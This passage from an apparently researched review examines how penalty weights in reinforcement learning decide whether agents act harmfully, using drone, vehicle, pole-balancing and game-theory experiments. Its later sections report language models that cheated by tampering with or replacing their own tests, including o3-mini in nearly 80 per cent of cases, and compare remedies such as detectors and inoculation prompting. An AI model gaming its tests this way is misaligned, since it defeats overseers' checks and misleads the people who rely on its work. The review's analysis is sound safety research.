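| Drone | 1 | 47.3% | 0.62 m | 1.00 m |
| Drone | 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.004 m | 1.14 m |

(The typical error is the average over the middle half of the runs. For the vehicle, it covers only sideways position.)

The heavy penalty worked in both tasks, but it doubled the vehicle's position error because the agents stayed further inside the lane than necessary. With the light penalty, the drone's safety varied between runs. At least one of the ten agents was never safe, though on average they were safe close to half the time.

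The estimate for the vehicle suggests that crossing the line was worthwhile at a penalty of 1 but not at 1,000, though this can't be the whole explanation. Yun and colleagues' own method passes every action through a layer that allows only safe ones. Its vehicles never left the lane, had the same typical position error as the lightly penalised ones and made smaller errors in speed and heading. So even at a penalty of 1, there was a harmless policy that apparently earned more than the policies the lightly penalised agents had learned. The drone results show the same pattern, with a typical position error of 0.59 metres for the safe method and 1.00 for the light penalty.

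The lightly penalised agents were harmful partly because they had learned the task badly. A vehicle that ends up 8 metres outside its lane is also failing to follow the path. The comparison therefore combines the effects of the weight and of poor training, and two settings aren't enough to separate them.

Yun and colleagues also tried an automatically adjusted multiplier with a limit of zero on expected harm. It was far less safe than the fixed penalty of 1,000, with only 30 per cent of vehicle episodes and 59 per cent of drone episodes safe. In the vehicle task, however, it had less than half the position error of the fixed penalty. The safety result contrasts with studies in which automatic adjustment matched or beat the best fixed weight, though a limit of exactly zero is a hard case for such methods.

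### A penalty tuned for performance

Many papers report only the penalty chosen after tuning. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, ended an episode with a reward of −30 whenever a simulated pole or cart broke a safety limit. They chose −30 because Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm, performed best with that value.

The size of the −30 penalty relative to the reward differs between the tasks. In one, a cart balances a pole and earns the square of its distance from the centre, up to 0.81 points per step, for as many as 1,000 steps. The penalty equals only about 37 steps of reward at the edge, so a cart that commits a violation early loses far more in future reward than in the penalty itself.

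In another task, the agent must hold a pole upright for 200 steps and loses the square of the tilt angle, in radians, at every step. A violation stops further losses. Ignoring discounting, an agent whose pole typically tilts 22 degrees loses about 30 points over the episode. If the penalty for a violation is −30, an agent early in training that can't do better than this gains nothing by keeping the pole up, although the same penalty is more than enough to deter a competent agent.

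Soft Actor-Critic still broke the safety limits many times during training in all four tasks. Tuning the penalty for performance selects a value that helps the agent learn, which may be far from the value at which harmful behaviour no longer yields more reward than harmless behaviour.

### Weights on another agent's interests

Harm between agents can depend on a weight in the same way. In the active-inference experiment described at the start, the weight at which agents switched from defection to cooperation varied with conditions.

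In the prisoner's dilemma, the weight at which an agent does better to cooperate than to defect can depend on what its partner does. Suppose that two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. An agent gives weight e to the other's payoff and 1 − e to its own. Against a partner that cooperates, cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores 5(1 − e), so cooperating is better once e exceeds 0.4. Against a partner that defects, cooperating scores 5e and defecting scores 1, so cooperating is better once e exceeds 0.2.

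The tipping point is twice as high with a cooperative partner as with a hostile one. When both agents are learning, each one's behaviour moves the other's tipping point. The threshold found in a sweep over e may therefore not hold for a different partner, so the published results need to include how the partner behaved.

### A changed reward model and 200 missing prompts

The boldest claim about sudden changes in language models comes from Xu's training experiment, which used a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles both images and text. The training prompts covered safety, human values and general tasks, and each class had its own reward model to score the answers.

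Xu trained three versions of a model, with Model-1 as the baseline. Model-2 used the same data and class proportions but a slightly modified safety reward model. Model-3 used the original reward models but left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Both models differed greatly from Model-1 on safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training data. Xu calls the effect of the modified reward model strong evidence that a small change in reward can shift the final policy.

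The evidence seems weaker than that. Xu doesn't report how much the reward model changed, for instance as the average difference between the old and new scores for the same answers. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the large effect came from a small change or a large one. The experiment also had no intermediate settings, so the results could reflect either a jump or a steep slope.

The difference could also be due to chance, because Xu describes one model for each condition. Two models trained with the same rewards but different random seeds might also have differed on these benchmarks. Xu does report that a second training framework gave comparable training curves and final performance, which is some reassurance. Repeating each condition several times would settle the question, but that is expensive with a model of this size.

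When each class of prompt has its own reward model, removing prompts can act like changing a reward weight, because the share of prompts in a class determines how often its reward shapes an update. The 200 prompts lay on the boundary between safe and unsafe requests, where the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness are most likely to conflict, so a small change in the data there could plausibly matter more than the same change elsewhere.

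Xu also cites experiments by Liang and colleagues on mixing training data from several fields. Leaving out a single dataset, such as one of science questions, produced large and uneven changes in performance on the others. Xu accepts that this evidence is only suggestive, because dropping a whole dataset may change the effective reward a lot.

### Comparing a reward with its absence

Other evidence about language models compares only two conditions. In work on OpenAI's o3-mini that Xu discusses, the model tried to cheat in nearly 80 per cent of cases when trained with a grader that only checked whether programs passed their tests, but didn't cheat when trained with one that penalised tampering with the tests. The behaviour therefore switches somewhere between no penalty and the penalty used.

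Fu and colleagues trained models to reason better, rewarding correct answers but not compliance with the user's instructions about matters such as format and length. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the share of correct answers rose from 13.6 to 28.4 per cent, while the share of answers that met all of the user's constraints fell from 16.0 to 10.5 per cent. Xu, who also cites Fu and colleagues, proposes adding a reward for following instructions. A sweep over that reward's weight would show whether instruction-following returns gradually or all at once, but Fu and colleagues tested only a weight of zero.

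Wong and colleagues, whose coding model could replace its own tests, first compared several remedies at one penalty, equal to the reward for a correct answer. They trained three models for each remedy. With no remedy, the models cheated on 79 per cent of test problems. With a perfect detector, the penalty reduced this to about zero, and leaving flagged answers out of training reduced it to 0.9 per cent. Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is welcome and removing this instruction afterwards, gave modest protection that varied a good deal between runs.

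Three runs per detector were too few to compare the imperfect detectors reliably. With an artificial detector that was right 90 per cent of the time, one of the three penalised runs still learned to cheat. With a probe that was right only 80 per cent of the time, none did. This suggested that the probe was better than its accuracy implied, but the later, larger set of experiments did not support that. If each run has a one-in-three chance of learning to cheat under either detector, there is still a 30 per cent chance that all three runs with a given detector will stay honest.

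### How finely researchers varied the weights

Of the penalty experiments described so far, only the sweep of 25 multipliers by Spoor and colleagues was clearly fine enough to locate a threshold. Most of the others compared two to eight settings. Prime Intellect's experiments mainly varied the starting frequency of a behaviour and the difficulty of the task, so they give more evidence about how quickly a policy switches than about the weight at which it switches.

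The table shows how precisely four of the coarser experiments locate the change in behaviour. In the two coding experiments, the change is the point where the measured share of cheating, or of suspicious runs, falls below half.

| Study | Task | Weights tried | Change lies between | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | coding, HackTrace probe, some faulty tests | 4 | 0.5 and 1 | 2 |
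| Hochberg's reanalysis | coding, visible and full tests | 4 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | drone without its filter | 4 | 1 and 10 | 10 |
| Yun and colleagues | vehicle and drone | 2 | 1 and 1,000 | 1,000 |

Some experiments show only that the switch happens above or below a certain weight. Khalifa and colleagues found little cheating at 0.25, the smallest penalty they tested, so the switch in those runs could happen anywhere between zero and 0.25.

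Hochberg's figures are the best available data on the share of runs that switch, because they cover 86 to 90 runs at each of three penalties. Fitting the dose-response curve from the previous section to the three penalised groups gives a halfway point of about 1.2 and a steepness k of about 0.8. At that steepness, reducing the share of suspicious runs from 50 to 10 per cent takes a 14-fold increase in the penalty, compared with a 25 per cent increase in the hypothetical sweep with k ≈ 10.

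This gradual curve, like Spoor and colleagues' smoothed averages, could hide abrupt switches in individual models, especially if the runs also differed in their detectors or other settings. Testing for such switches would take many runs that differ only in the penalty and the random seed.

A finer sweep needn't take much more computation than the experiments researchers already run. Starting from penalties of 1 and 1,000, bisecting the range with six more weights would locate the threshold to within about 11 per cent. At ten runs per weight, that means training 60 more agents for each task. Yun and colleagues trained 80 for each task to compare their method with seven others.
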